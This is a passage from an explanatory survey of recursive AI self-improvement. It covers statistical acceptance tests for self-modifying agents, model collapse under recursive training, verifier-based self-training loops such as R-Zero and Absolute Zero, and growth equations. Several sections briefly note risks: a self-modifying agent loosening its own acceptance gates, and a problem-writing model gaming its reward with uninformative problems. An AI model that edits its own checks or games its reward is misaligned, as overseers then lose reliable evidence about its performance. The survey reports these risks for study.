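*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) applies statistical methods for limiting mistakes of this kind to self-modification. The system compares each proposed version with the current one on fresh evidence and adopts it only if the result passes a statistical test. The tests share an *error budget*, the total probability of ever accepting a change that brings no improvement.

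One way to keep the overall chance of a mistake within 5% is to allow test k an error probability of 0.05/(k(k + 1)). The first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the third 0.42%. However many tests follow, these probabilities never add up to more than 5%. The chance of at least one mistake cannot exceed their sum, so it also stays within 5%. This holds even though each proposal depends on earlier results, as long as every test is valid given those results.

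If the system keeps the same measure of success throughout and cannot rewrite the tests or the record of its budget, it has at least a 95% chance of never accepting a change that fails to improve that measure. This is consistent with Moser and colleagues' theorem, which rules out a perfect gate, because the guarantee allows some error and covers only one chosen measure.

In one demonstration, the system trained an image classifier and then tried different learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the weights. It compared each candidate with the current model on 25,000 random draws from a separate set of images. The first candidate was right where the current model was wrong 3,941 times, and the reverse happened 954 times. The second candidate had looked 0.43 percentage points better during development, but in the new draws the counts were 401 and 405, so the system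 kept the current model. Without this second test, it would have adopted the second candidate based on the development result.

On a simple numerical problem, a policy of adopting whatever looked better in a quick trial accepted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of runs. Wu and colleagues observed no such mistakes with their method, but it needed about nine times as many comparisons and raised the final success rate only from 75.8% to 77.7%. A simpler rule that allowed each test a 5% error did equally well with fewer comparisons. In four other simulations, the shared error budget led to fewer mistakes than the simpler rule but worse final performance, because it also rejected useful changes.

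Small gains are especially hard to confirm. According to a formula in the paper, about 3,700 comparisons are enough to give the tenth test a 90% chance of accepting a 10-point improvement, and about 370,000 are enough for a 1-point improvement. More efficient tests may need fewer, but the Darwin machine's most thorough evaluation used only 200 tasks.

A fixed lifetime error budget can also limit the number of changes. Suppose that no test result is more than 1,000 times as likely when a change helps as when it does not. A test with an error allowance of α then accepts a change with probability at most 1,000α. Since the allowances add up to at most 0.05, the expected number of accepted changes over the machine's life is at most 50. Wu and colleagues prove a general version of this result. A machine can escape the limit by gathering more evidence for later tests, but those tests then use more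 resources.

### When self-modification destroys the ability to generalise

An agent may also change itself so that its test results no longer reliably predict how it will perform on new cases. A change can raise its performance on the evidence it has while weakening the conditions it needs to learn from evidence. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) call this conflict the *utility-learning tension* in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*.

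An agent might sort numbers into two classes using the sign of a polynomial, whose degree it can raise whenever that improves the fit. With ten examples, a polynomial of degree 9 can match any labels, even ones from coin flips, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the agent will classify an eleventh example correctly.

The theorem uses a measure of capacity called the *VC dimension*, the largest number of examples that a family of predictors can label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree d in this example, it is d + 1. Under the theorem, the agent is guaranteed to learn from enough examples, whatever the source of the data, if and only if the set of all predictors it could reach by modifying itself under its own rules has a finite VC dimension.

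Wang and colleagues propose two gates. A change must improve the results on separate validation data by a set margin, and the new version must stay within a capacity limit fixed in advance. With high probability, each accepted change then reduces the true error by at least τ. If the error starts at 30%, the lowest possible error within the capacity limit is 10%, and τ is one percentage point, the agent can accept at most 20 changes. The agent must also be unable to alter the gates, since it might gain in the short run by loosening them.

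The theorem covers the worst case, so an agent that loses the guarantee may still learn. Large neural networks often generalise well on real data despite having enough capacity to memorise their training examples. The proof that an agent will increase its capacity without limit also assumes that its utility directly rewards capacity, which few designers would intend. The theorem is most useful as a warning about coding agents that keep adding tools, stored examples and special cases until they pass a fixed set of tests.

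### What a rising curve shows

The Darwin machine's curve is good evidence that an agent can repeatedly edit its own harness and become better at programming, including on some tasks not used to select agents. The curve and the fixed-rewriter comparison together suggest that the improved agents are also better at making further improvements. Neither finding shows that the gains will continue to compound.

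The Darwin machine's score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%. An agent could make the same rise over 80 iterations by gaining 20 points in the first 40 and 10 in the next 40. If its gains kept halving every 40 iterations, its score would never pass 60%. If its gains instead grew over the 80 iterations, one lucky discovery might be the cause. Benchmark scores cannot exceed 100%, so a system that kept improving would eventually need harder tasks to show it.

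The SWE-bench run took about two weeks, and the better agents generally cost more to run than the starting agent. If each generation needs more computation and testing than the last, progress per dollar can slow down while progress per iteration stays the same. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the frozen model limits what the system can achieve, and they leave open whether a longer run would bring further gains.

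A more direct test of compounding would be to give the agents from iterations 0, 40 and 80 the same unfamiliar program to improve, with the same budget, and compare the results on new tasks. If the agent from iteration 80 did no better than the one from iteration 40, the agents' ability to improve programs would have levelled off, even if their benchmark score was still rising.

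## Training models on their own outputs: when quality decays

The Darwin Gödel Machine never changed the language model inside its agents, but other experiments do change the model. Researchers train a first model on real data, then train each later model on samples from the one before it. They test every model on real data.

The basic experiment trains each model on unfiltered samples from the previous one, so it shows what happens to a loop without a verifier. The usual result is model collapse, a loss of variety and accuracy over the generations. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) distinguishes two stages. Models first lose information about rare cases, which is early collapse. By late collapse, their output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has far less variety.

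"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" traces collapse to three sources of error: samples are finite, a model may be too simple to represent the data, and training is imperfect. Finite sampling alone is enough to cause collapse.

### A normal distribution refitted to its own samples

Suppose the real data follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The first model is a normal distribution fitted to 100 real values by *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those values most probable. The best mean is the sample average, x̄, and the best variance is the average squared distance from it:

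s² = (1/100) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

On average, s² is slightly too small. The average squared distance from the true mean μ would be σ² in expectation. Measuring from x̄ instead lowers it by (x̄ − μ)², which is σ²/100 on average. So:

E[s²] = σ² − σ²/100 = 0.99σ²

The second model is fitted to 100 values drawn from the first, so its expected variance is 1% smaller than the first model's. After t generations the expected variance is 0.99ᵗσ², which is 90% of the original after 10 generations, 37% after 100 and 5% after 300.

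A typical run retains less variance than this average, because a few runs with unusually high variance pull the average up. In the median run, only about 13% of the variance remains after 100 generations. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for defining collapse by what happens in a single run, since developers of large models cannot afford to train many runs and average them.

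Dividing by 99 instead of 100 makes the variance estimate correct on average, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. With this correction, the median run has about 36% of its original variance left after 100 generations.

The mean also drifts, because each fit adds a small error and no real data correct it. With maximum-likelihood fitting, the distribution eventually shrinks to a single point. That point's expected squared distance from the true mean is σ², the same as for one value drawn at random from the original data.

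Using more data slows the decay. With n values per generation, each generation multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/n, so the variance takes about n generations to fall to 37% of its starting value. With a million values per generation, that is about a million generations. The proof therefore establishes that such a loop must eventually collapse, but not that the next few models will be noticeably worse.

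### Why rare cases vanish first

Small samples often miss rare cases. Suppose that 30% of a large set of animal photographs show dogs and 1% show otters. A random sample of 100 photographs will almost certainly include dogs, but has a 37% chance of including no otters. If it includes none, a model that copies the sample's proportions gives otters a probability of zero, and later generations trained only on its outputs cannot produce them either.

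If the otters survive one round, they face a similar risk in the next. Eventually only one kind of animal remains. Shumailov and colleagues show that each kind's chance of being the survivor equals its original share, so the otters have a 1% chance.

As a normal distribution narrows, rare values gradually become rarer. At first, about one value in 370 lies more than three standard deviations from the mean. Once the variance has fallen to 37% of its original value, values beyond that same distance occur about once in 1.4 million draws, assuming the mean has not moved.

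### Text and images

Shumailov and colleagues tested language models using OPT-125m, a small model that Meta had already trained on a large amount of text. They *fine-tuned* it, or trained it further, on a collection of Wikipedia articles called wikitext2. The model was given each passage of 64 tokens and generated the next 64. The researchers used these continuations, a dataset as large as the original, to fine-tune the next generation.

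They measured *perplexity* on real test articles. A perplexity of 34 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real articles had reduced mean perplexity from 115 to 34.

In one version of the experiment, later generations trained on none of the original articles. The paper describes the drop in performance as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean that perplexity rose from 20 to 28 or that it rose by 20 to 28 points. In the other version, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and performance fell only slightly.

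The published examples, which run to generation 9, are more striking than the scores. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model wrote a muddled but relevant paragraph on architecture, while the generation 9 model wrote a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Discouraging the models from repeating themselves made them worse, doubling their perplexity.

This experiment did not isolate the effect of finite samples. Shumailov and colleagues generated the text with *beam search*, which compares several possible continuations and keeps the most probable. Beam search favours common phrases even when the model is perfectly accurate, so it can narrow the data by itself.

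Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of preference directly in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*. "MAD" stands for Model Autophagy Disorder, their name for the decay. They trained one type of image model on photographs of faces and another on handwritten digits, starting from scratch in each generation. A setting λ controlled how strongly sampling favoured typical images, and λ = 1 meant no preference.

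For a normal distribution, sampling with this preference multiplies the variance by λ each generation. In the example with 100 values, the expected variance after ten generations would be about 10% of its original value for λ = 0.8, compared with 90% for λ = 1, so a mild preference for typical samples can reduce variance far more than chance alone.

In the image experiments, both quality and variety fell when sampling did not favour typical images. The faces developed a cross-hatched pattern that grew stronger with each generation, and the digits were illegible by the tenth. When sampling favoured typical images, the digits stayed legible, but the output shrank towards a single set of ten digits. A developer who judged only the quality of individual images would have missed this loss of variety.

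In the face experiment, keeping the original photographs in the training set slowed the decline in quality. Adding fresh real data in each generation worked better, and quality settled at a level that did not depend on the first model. In simulations with normal distributions and a preference for typical samples, a limited amount of synthetic data helped, but too much did harm. The useful ratio of synthetic to real data fell as the amount of real data grew.

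### Replacing data or adding to it

Most of these experiments discarded earlier data in each generation. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) object that old text stays on the web when a new model appears. They compared *replacement*, in which each model trains only on its predecessor's output, with *accumulation*, in which new synthetic data are added to the original data and all earlier synthetic data.

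Their theory uses linear regression, where a model predicts a number from several inputs by giving each input a weight. Fitting the weights to noisy real data leaves an error, e₁. The model then labels the same inputs with its own predictions plus fresh noise. A second model fitted only to these labels has error e₁ + e₂, where e₂ comes from the new noise. If each generation's labels replace the previous ones, the nth model has error e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ. These errors are independent and equally large on average, so the expected squared error is n times that of the first model.

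Under accumulation, the second model fits both sets of data. The real data alone would give the error e₁ and the synthetic data e₁ + e₂, so fitting both gives the average, e₁ + e₂/2. The third model averages over three sets:

(e₁ + (e₁ + e₂) + (e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃)) / 3 = e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/3

The pattern continues, so the expected squared error of model n is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² times that of the first model. This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

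Accumulation also gives later models more data. To check whether this explains the difference, Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered a third case, in which each model trains on a dataset as large as the accumulated one but made entirely by its predecessor. The error then grows more slowly than under ordinary replacement, but still without limit.

| Squared error, relative to the first model | Generation 10 | Generation 100 | Limit |
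|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 10 | 100 | none |
| Replacement with growing datasets | 2.93 | 5.19 | none |
| Accumulation | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |

By generation 100, only 1% of the accumulated data are real, and the bound on the error still holds. The theorem assumes that each generation adds the same amount of data. It also assumes that the true relationship is linear, so it doesn't cover errors that come from a model too simple for its data. The error never falls below the first model's, so the theorem doesn't show that synthetic data help.

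Gerstgrasser and colleagues then trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the "real" data were synthetic. The smallest model had a test loss of 1.82 in the first generation. Under replacement, the loss rose to 2.39 by the fourth generation and 2.91 by the tenth. Under accumulation, it fell to 1.74 by the fourth generation. The larger models showed the same pattern.

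The improvement under accumulation may only reflect longer training. In one test on a fifth of the stories, the loss fell from 2.56 to 2.28 after three rounds of added synthetic data, when the model made one pass through four times as much text. Three passes through the original stories alone gave a loss of 1.99, so repeating the original stories helped more than adding synthetic ones.

Results varied for other kinds of data. When data accumulated, error stayed roughly constant over eight generations in a model of molecular shapes but kept rising slowly in one image model. Glasses and accessories disappeared from the faces that the image model generated.

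### What counts as collapse

Alemohammad and colleagues had also tried accumulation with their face model. The distance between its images and real ones doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They concluded that keeping real data only delays the decay, whereas Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same curve as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain the disagreement by different definitions. They found eight in 28 papers, which fall into three families:

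- Error on real data rises. Some papers count any rise, others only a catastrophic rise or one without limit.
- The output changes its shape. It may lose variety or rare cases, blur distinct categories together, or include things that the real data never contained.
- Additional data become less useful than they were with real data alone.

In the linear-regression result for accumulation, the error can grow by up to 64%. Under the first family, this is a collapse if any rise counts, but not if the error has to grow without limit.

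A single paper can also use more than one definition of collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues note that in an earlier version of the OPT-125m experiment, perplexity levelled off 12.5% to 50% above the first model's, so error did not grow without limit. (This range also suggests that "from 20 to 28" means perplexity rose from 20 to 28.) The experiment counted as a collapse because later generations wrote text the original model would never have produced.

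Rylan Schaeffer, Sanmi Koyejo and their co-authors forecast that error will not grow catastrophically or without limit when developers train on growing, improving and accumulating data. They expect some rare cases to disappear, but do not know how many or how fast. Schaeffer and Koyejo also co-wrote the paper on accumulation, so the forecast is not an independent verdict on the dispute. The classification of definitions is useful whether or not the forecast is correct.

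They also calculate how long total collapse would take if each model copied the proportions in its sample, as in the animal example. The expected number of generations grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. With roughly a quadrillion tokens of public text, people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset. This is reassuring only about total collapse, because rare items can disappear much sooner. An item that appears on average once in a dataset has about a 37% chance of being absent from the next one, whether the dataset holds a hundred items or a quadrillion.

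### Tests closer to real training

Developers choose their training data, and they often have a model rephrase existing text rather than write new text from scratch. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), a Meta study, tested mixtures of synthetic and web text on more than 1,000 language models. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training only on rephrased text was no faster than training on web text, and training only on synthetic textbooks led to notably higher loss on many kinds of text.

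These results are better evidence about current practice than experiments on a chain of models with no real data. However, they concern the data mixture for one training run, so they do not show what happens when the resulting model rewrites the text for the next model, and so on for ten generations.

*Context Collapse* (2026) reports that Dohmatob and others proved that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. This is compatible with bounded error under accumulation, because a model can stop improving without getting worse. Suppose, for example, that 0.1% of the records in a survey of people's heights are 10 cm too high. Collecting more records of the same kind removes the random error, but the average remains 0.01 cm too high, which hardly matters here. For models trained on synthetic data, the practical question is how large the remaining error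 is.

Some of the fastest reported collapses may come from a software setting. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) examined vLLM, a common program for running language models, which uses random numbers to choose each token. If a user sets one *seed* (the number that fixes the random sequence) for a whole batch of requests, every request gets the same random numbers. The same words then tend to be chosen at the same positions in thousands of texts. Training on those texts makes the words more probable, and reusing the seed in the next generation favours them again.

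In one model's output, the share of distinct four-word sequences fell from 98% to 15% in three generations when requests used a repeated, shared seed. It stayed above 99% when each request had a separate seed. Liu and Han found signs of the same seed-sharing fault in data released with a peer-reviewed study of model collapse. The fault cannot explain the OPT-125m result, which used beam search, because beam search does not use random draws.

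After the seed was corrected, five of the eight models tested drifted slowly, as the theory predicts, but the other three became incoherent within three generations. The number of distinct sequences stayed high for those three, so that measure alone would not have revealed the failure.

On the web, models also learn from each other's output. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) describes this as a network and proves, for a range of settings, that a model collapses if data can reach it from an unstable source, directly or through other models. A model that trains entirely on synthetic data can avoid collapse if its source is stable. The origin of the data therefore matters more than the proportion of synthetic text.

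### What follows for recursive self-improvement

Shumailov and colleagues' proofs cover a closed loop in which each model trains only on a limited sample from its predecessor. In the normal-distribution example, later models' only information about the real population comes from the first 100 values, and each round of sampling makes that information less precise. (Their 2025 correction fixed the sentence stating which data sources the theory excludes.) Outside these conditions, model quality may decay, level off or remain stable. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* predicts that, in one simplified kind of neural network, successive models trained on generated data can settle on an orderly dataset.

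*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* treats model collapse as a bottleneck for RSI. This is true for a system that must learn from its own unfiltered output, but developers can keep their real data, add more, and select what goes into training. For instance, a verifier that rejects faulty programs adds information that the model's samples did not contain.

Most collapse experiments also measure how closely a model matches its original data, but a model could become worse at imitating Wikipedia while becoming better at AI research. For example, a company that wants faster training code does not need its model to write code as varied as human programmers' code. Recursive self-improvement can work without training on model outputs, as when Claude speeds up a training script.

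The absence of collapse is also not evidence for RSI. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) distinguishes *mitigating* decay, where quality levels off below the first model's, from *preventing* it, where later models are at least as good as the first. Earlier research had not found a way to fully prevent decay in a closed loop without outside knowledge, and the paper presents its method as the first that lets a model train repeatedly on its own output without decaying. Even full prevention requires only that quality not fall, while RSI requires that greater capability speed up improvement.

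The Meta study bears on that stronger requirement. It found that larger models do not necessarily produce better training text than a model with about 8 billion parameters, so each generation may not give the next a greater advantage. Size is only a rough guide to capability, and rephrasing web pages may not require much capability. Still, at least for this kind of data, a developer cannot assume that a stronger model will write better training data.

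## Self-training with selection or checking

Repeatedly training a model on its own unfiltered outputs can lead to model collapse, but the training can instead improve the model if a verifier selects which outputs it learns from.

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each of 1,000 maths problems on any attempt, and makes eight independent attempts at each. A perfect checker keeps the correct answers, about 2,400 of the 8,000, and rejects the rest. The chance that all eight attempts at a problem fail is 0.7⁸, or about 6%, so about 94% of the problems yield at least one training example. Without the checker, the model would train on a mixture that is about 70% wrong. The improvement comes from the checker's information about which answers are right.

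If the checker also accepts 10% of wrong answers, it keeps the 2,400 correct answers and 560 of the 5,600 wrong ones, so 19% of the training examples are wrong, compared with 70% without checking. On harder problems, where only 5% of the model's answers are correct, the same checker keeps 400 correct answers and 760 wrong ones, so about two-thirds of the training examples are wrong.

The 94% figure also depends on every problem being equally hard. If the model always solves 30% of the problems and never solves the others, eight attempts yield examples for only 30%, and the model has nothing to learn from those. The method works on problems the model sometimes solves.

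### From answer keys to self-assessment

In 2022, Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced STaR, in which a model writes out its reasoning for problems with known answers, trains on the reasoning that led to the right answer, and repeats the process. Caglar Gulcehre and colleagues introduced ReST in 2023. It uses a learned scoring model instead of known answers, so it also works for tasks such as translation that have no single right answer. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Weizhe Yuan and colleagues had the same model write the answers and grade them.

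*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* also uses an automatic checker. The model attempts a problem several times, the checker scores each attempt, and training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. OpenAI's o1 was among the first models trained this way on a large scale.

STaR gets its information from an answer key. A model that grades its own answers has no such source, so it can improve only if it recognises good answers better than it produces them.

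### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) turned this condition into a measurement in *Mind the Gap*. Their *generation-verification gap* is the accuracy of the answers a model keeps after checking them itself, minus the accuracy of all its answers. If the model itself were the imperfect checker in the example, the answers it kept would be 81% accurate, compared with 30% for all its answers, a gap of 51 points. One round of training raises the model's accuracy by at least the gap, minus whatever the model loses by copying the selected answers imperfectly.

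Song and colleagues measured the gap by sampling 128 answers to each problem and having the model judge each answer once. In one method, the model gave a score from 1 to 10 with reasons. In another, they used the probability it assigned to the word "Correct". They then compared the answers that passed with the true solutions. Measuring the gap this way requires no training, which is useful because training can raise scores for other reasons. For example, two of their models gained more from the first round of training than the gap could explain, because they had also learned to put their answers in the required format.

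Real gaps are much smaller than 51 points. For four Qwen-2 models on maths problems, single checking methods gave gaps of 0.2 to 5.3 points. Accepting only answers that passed two different checks raised one model's gap to 7.7 points, so the methods make some different mistakes.

The gap in points did not grow steadily with model size, so Song and colleagues calculated a *relative gap*, which divides the gain on each problem by the room left for improvement. A gain of 4 points is 10% of the room for a model that starts at 60%, and 40% for one that starts at 90%. With some checking methods, the relative gap rose steadily with the computation used to train the original model. It may rise in proportion to the logarithm of that computation, in which case each tenfold increase in computation adds the same amount to the gap.

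Experiments that used separate models for generating and checking help explain the pattern. A stronger checker widened the gap, but a stronger generator narrowed it because its mistakes were harder to spot. A successor that is better at both may therefore gain no more points from checking its own work than its predecessor did.

The gap also depends on the task. On factual questions it was below one point for every Qwen-2 model tested, including one that answered 41% correctly. A model that does not know a fact usually cannot recognise the right answer either. On 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles, selection raised the accuracy of the largest Qwen-2 model from 9% to 26%, but smaller ones gained almost nothing. Checking a finished grid is easier than filling one in, but it can still be too hard for a particular model.

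When Song and colleagues repeated the loop on school maths problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate in models with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters.

The imperfect checker shows why this can happen. Further rounds filter out wrong answers that the checker accepts by chance, but not those it accepts every time. Suppose the checker always gives the same verdict on the same answer, and the model learns to reproduce the selected answers exactly. After one round, 81% of the model's answers are correct. The other 19% are all mistakes that the checker accepts, so a second round changes nothing. If the checker instead had a 10% chance of accepting a wrong answer each time it saw one, the second round would raise accuracy to 98%.

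### Models that write their own problems

A loop can also run out of useful problems, because a model learns nothing from problems it always solves or never solves. Some recent systems therefore have the model write new problems.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used a single model to propose coding tasks and solve them. Each task consists of a program, an input and the resulting output. The model is given some of these and has to predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits several examples. A Python interpreter runs the code, so the answer key does not depend on the model's judgment. The system rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different outputs when run twice.

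The model's reward for proposing a task is 1 minus its success rate at solving it, or zero if it always succeeds or always fails. A task it solves in one attempt out of eight earns 0.875, and one it solves in seven out of eight earns 0.125. The published run started from a single program that returned its input.

After this training, a 7-billion-parameter coding model improved its average on outside tests from 40.2 to 50.4. Its maths average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on code. The 3-billion-parameter version gained 5.7 points overall, and the 14-billion-parameter version gained about 13. On tests resembling the training tasks, the smallest model levelled off after about 200 training steps, while the two larger ones kept improving.

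Training the model to propose better tasks contributed little to its improvement. In a comparison with another 7-billion-parameter model, the full system scored 46.8, while a version that wrote tasks but got no reward for their quality scored 45.4. The model scored 39.8 before training, so most of the gain came from practice on checked tasks.

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu et al., 2025) removes the external checker. It uses two copies of one model, a Challenger that writes maths questions and a Solver that answers them. The Solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label. The Challenger's reward is highest when half the answers match the label, and is lower for repetitive questions. In each round, the Challenger writes 8,000 questions, and the system keeps those for which three to seven of the ten answers match the label. The Solver then trains on these questions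 to give the most common answer.

The average maths scores for three sizes of model were:

| Parameters | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 4 billion | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

Every model made most of its gain in the first round, and every model later declined. Majority voting is one likely cause. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, the wrong answer tends to become the label, and training makes it more common. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o to check samples of the labels and found that their accuracy fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. The questions had also become harder. The first-round Solver answered 59% of the first round's questions correctly, but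 only 47% of the third round's. (These figures treat GPT-4o as always right, so they are approximate.)

### Why the gains stop

Larger models kept improving for longer in both R-Zero and Absolute Zero, but size alone does not determine when improvement stops. In *Tool-R0* (2026), where models practise using software tools, the smaller models typically peaked around the third of five rounds, while a 3-billion-parameter model was still improving at the end. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) tested a loop that instead trains a model to imitate a target set of answers. A 4-billion-parameter model stopped improving after the third of six rounds, as one would expect when the target answers limit how much a model can improve.

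The model that writes the problems can also exploit its reward. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) explains that most such systems score a problem only by how often the solver succeeds. Over time, the problem-writer learns to produce artificially complicated problems that have the right success rate but teach nothing useful. The problems can also be less varied than they look. *R-Diverse* (2026) points out that questions with different wording may exercise the same skill, and that checking for repetition within one batch misses questions that return in later rounds.

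*Survive or Collapse* (2026) compares the effects of rewards and of the filter that decides which tasks enter training. In its experiments, a model predicted the output of short programs. Removing the filter caused irreversible collapse under every reward design. The same happened in a tiny artificial programming language, which rules out explanations based on quirks of Python. Giving the task-writer access to true answers made the collapse faster if the solver was still learning from its own judgments, so reliable checking in one part of a loop does not necessarily protect the rest.

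R-Zero's scores dropped less when Huang and colleagues removed its filter. The 4-billion-parameter model's average score fell from 49.1 to 47.4 in maths and from 31.2 to 26.7 in general reasoning.

Several newer systems again use material from outside the model. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes SPICE, which takes its questions and reference answers from documents, and R-Few, which uses some labelled examples. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), a model writes its own questions but relies on an external search environment to improve. R-Zero also worked well as preparation for ordinary training, since the 4-billion-parameter model scored 2.35 points higher when it trained on human-labelled problems after R-Zero than when it trained on those problems alone.

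### New abilities or more reliable ones?

A model can score higher because it has learned to solve new problems, or because it more often solves problems it could already solve sometimes. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these two explanations. Some of the same researchers also worked on Absolute Zero.

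They used a measure called *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 counts problems that the model can solve even if it rarely does. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on 2,000 competition maths problems, then tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
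| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Accuracy nearly tripled, but the model could no longer solve some problems within 256 attempts. To see how this can happen, suppose a model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 2%. Training raises the success rate on A to 90% and lowers the rate on B to 0.1%. Average accuracy rises from 11% to 45%, but the chance of solving B at least once in 256 attempts falls from 99% to 23%.

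Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in coding problems, in problems that include images, and with models of up to 32 billion parameters. On a 30-problem maths competition, one original model solved 23 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of coding problems, however, the trained model solved one that the original had missed.

With enough attempts, a model may reach the right answer by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in that competition. For five of the six problems they could classify, the original model had produced at least one valid argument. The coding results are also hard to explain by luck, because a program has to pass a set of tests.

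They conclude that current reinforcement learning mainly makes existing reasoning more reliable. They argue that a language model can write so many different texts that it almost never finds a successful approach unless its earlier training already makes that approach likely. Programs that learned Go by playing themselves had far fewer moves to explore. In the same study, a small model trained on a stronger model's reasoning solved more problems at every k, because that reasoning gave it new information.

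*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues instead that reinforcement learning with a curriculum, an ordered series of tasks, can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of the original model. The two positions are compatible if the result depends on the training method. Yue and colleagues found that more attempts per problem during training slightly improved pass@k, though the original model stayed ahead. They left open whether larger-scale training could reverse the result.

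Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new ability. If a job has 20 steps and a model gets each right 70% of the time, it completes the job in fewer than one attempt in a thousand. At 95% per step, it completes the job 36% of the time. Someone who needs the job done would reasonably call this a new ability, even though the model has not learned any new kind of step.

Greater reliability can therefore speed up AI research, which is enough for RSI in the broad sense. But if Yue and colleagues are right, the original model limits how far this kind of training can go. Their model was still well below that limit, since its accuracy after training was 28% and the original could solve 69% of the problems within 256 attempts. To get past such a limit, developers would need a better original model, a stronger teacher or a training method that explores more widely.

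### Research judgment and compounding gains

The successes so far are mostly in maths and code, where a checker can judge an answer quickly. Checking the 8,000 attempts in the opening example would take a little over two hours at one second each, but about 150 years if each attempt were a research idea that took a week to test. Laboratories can run experiments in parallel, but each one uses computing power, and researchers may still disagree about what its result means.

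Huang and colleagues acknowledge that R-Zero is hard to apply to tasks without a clear right answer. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the challenger and solver. But as the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* points out, a judge model's rewards are only as good as the model is competent. Such a judge could also teach a research model to write proposals that merely sound promising. Checking early results may help, provided they predict later ones.

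These experiments also do not establish whether one round of improvement makes the next one larger. The score of R-Zero's 4-billion-parameter model changed by +5.5, +0.4, +0.6 and −2.6 points over four rounds. Gains can shrink partly because only the hard problems on a test remain unsolved, but that does not explain the drop in the fourth round.

One comparison suggests that a better question-writer, or Challenger, helps. With an untrained Challenger, the 4-billion-parameter model made less than half of its full gain and an 8-billion-parameter model made about two-thirds, so training the Challenger helped the more capable model less. For gains to compound, each round's Challenger would have to improve the same solver faster than the previous round's Challenger did, and comparing a trained Challenger with an untrained one does not test this.

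## Growth equations with a runaway threshold

In most self-training experiments, the first round brings the largest gain and later rounds bring little. Runaway improvement would require later gains to stay the same size or grow. Growth equations represent capability as a single number and make this requirement exact.

Suppose that each unit of improvement in an AI system leads to k further units, as each neutron in the Chicago pile led to k new ones. A first unit leads to k more, those lead to k² more, and so on. If k is below 1, the total is finite:

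1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

The total is 2 for k = 0.5, 10 for k = 0.9 and 100 for k = 0.99. When k is 1 or more, the total has no limit.

k determines whether the total is bounded, but not how quickly it grows. With k = 0.9 and rounds that last a day, a total that starts at 1 reaches 9.9 in about six weeks. With k = 1.1 and rounds that last ten years, the same starting total takes 70 years to pass 10.

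The formula also assumes that k is the same in every round. The essay *Sustained Strong Recursion* illustrates how this can fail with someone who buys a single bond. The bond adds to the owner's income, but later earnings do not increase the bond's value, so it is a one-off gain rather than a feedback loop. Similarly, an AI system that removes a wasteful step from its training code speeds up every later training run, but it cannot remove the same step twice.

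### The growth exponent

A continuous version of the model replaces the rounds with a rate:

dA/dt = kAᵖ

Here A is capability, and k is now only a constant that sets the pace. The power p is the growth exponent. When capability doubles, the rate of improvement becomes 2ᵖ times as high. (Bostrom's equation takes this form whenever recalcitrance is a power of intelligence.)

Dividing both sides by Aᵖ and integrating from a starting level A₀ gives, for any p other than 1:

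A¹⁻ᵖ = A₀¹⁻ᵖ + (1 − p)kt

There are three cases:

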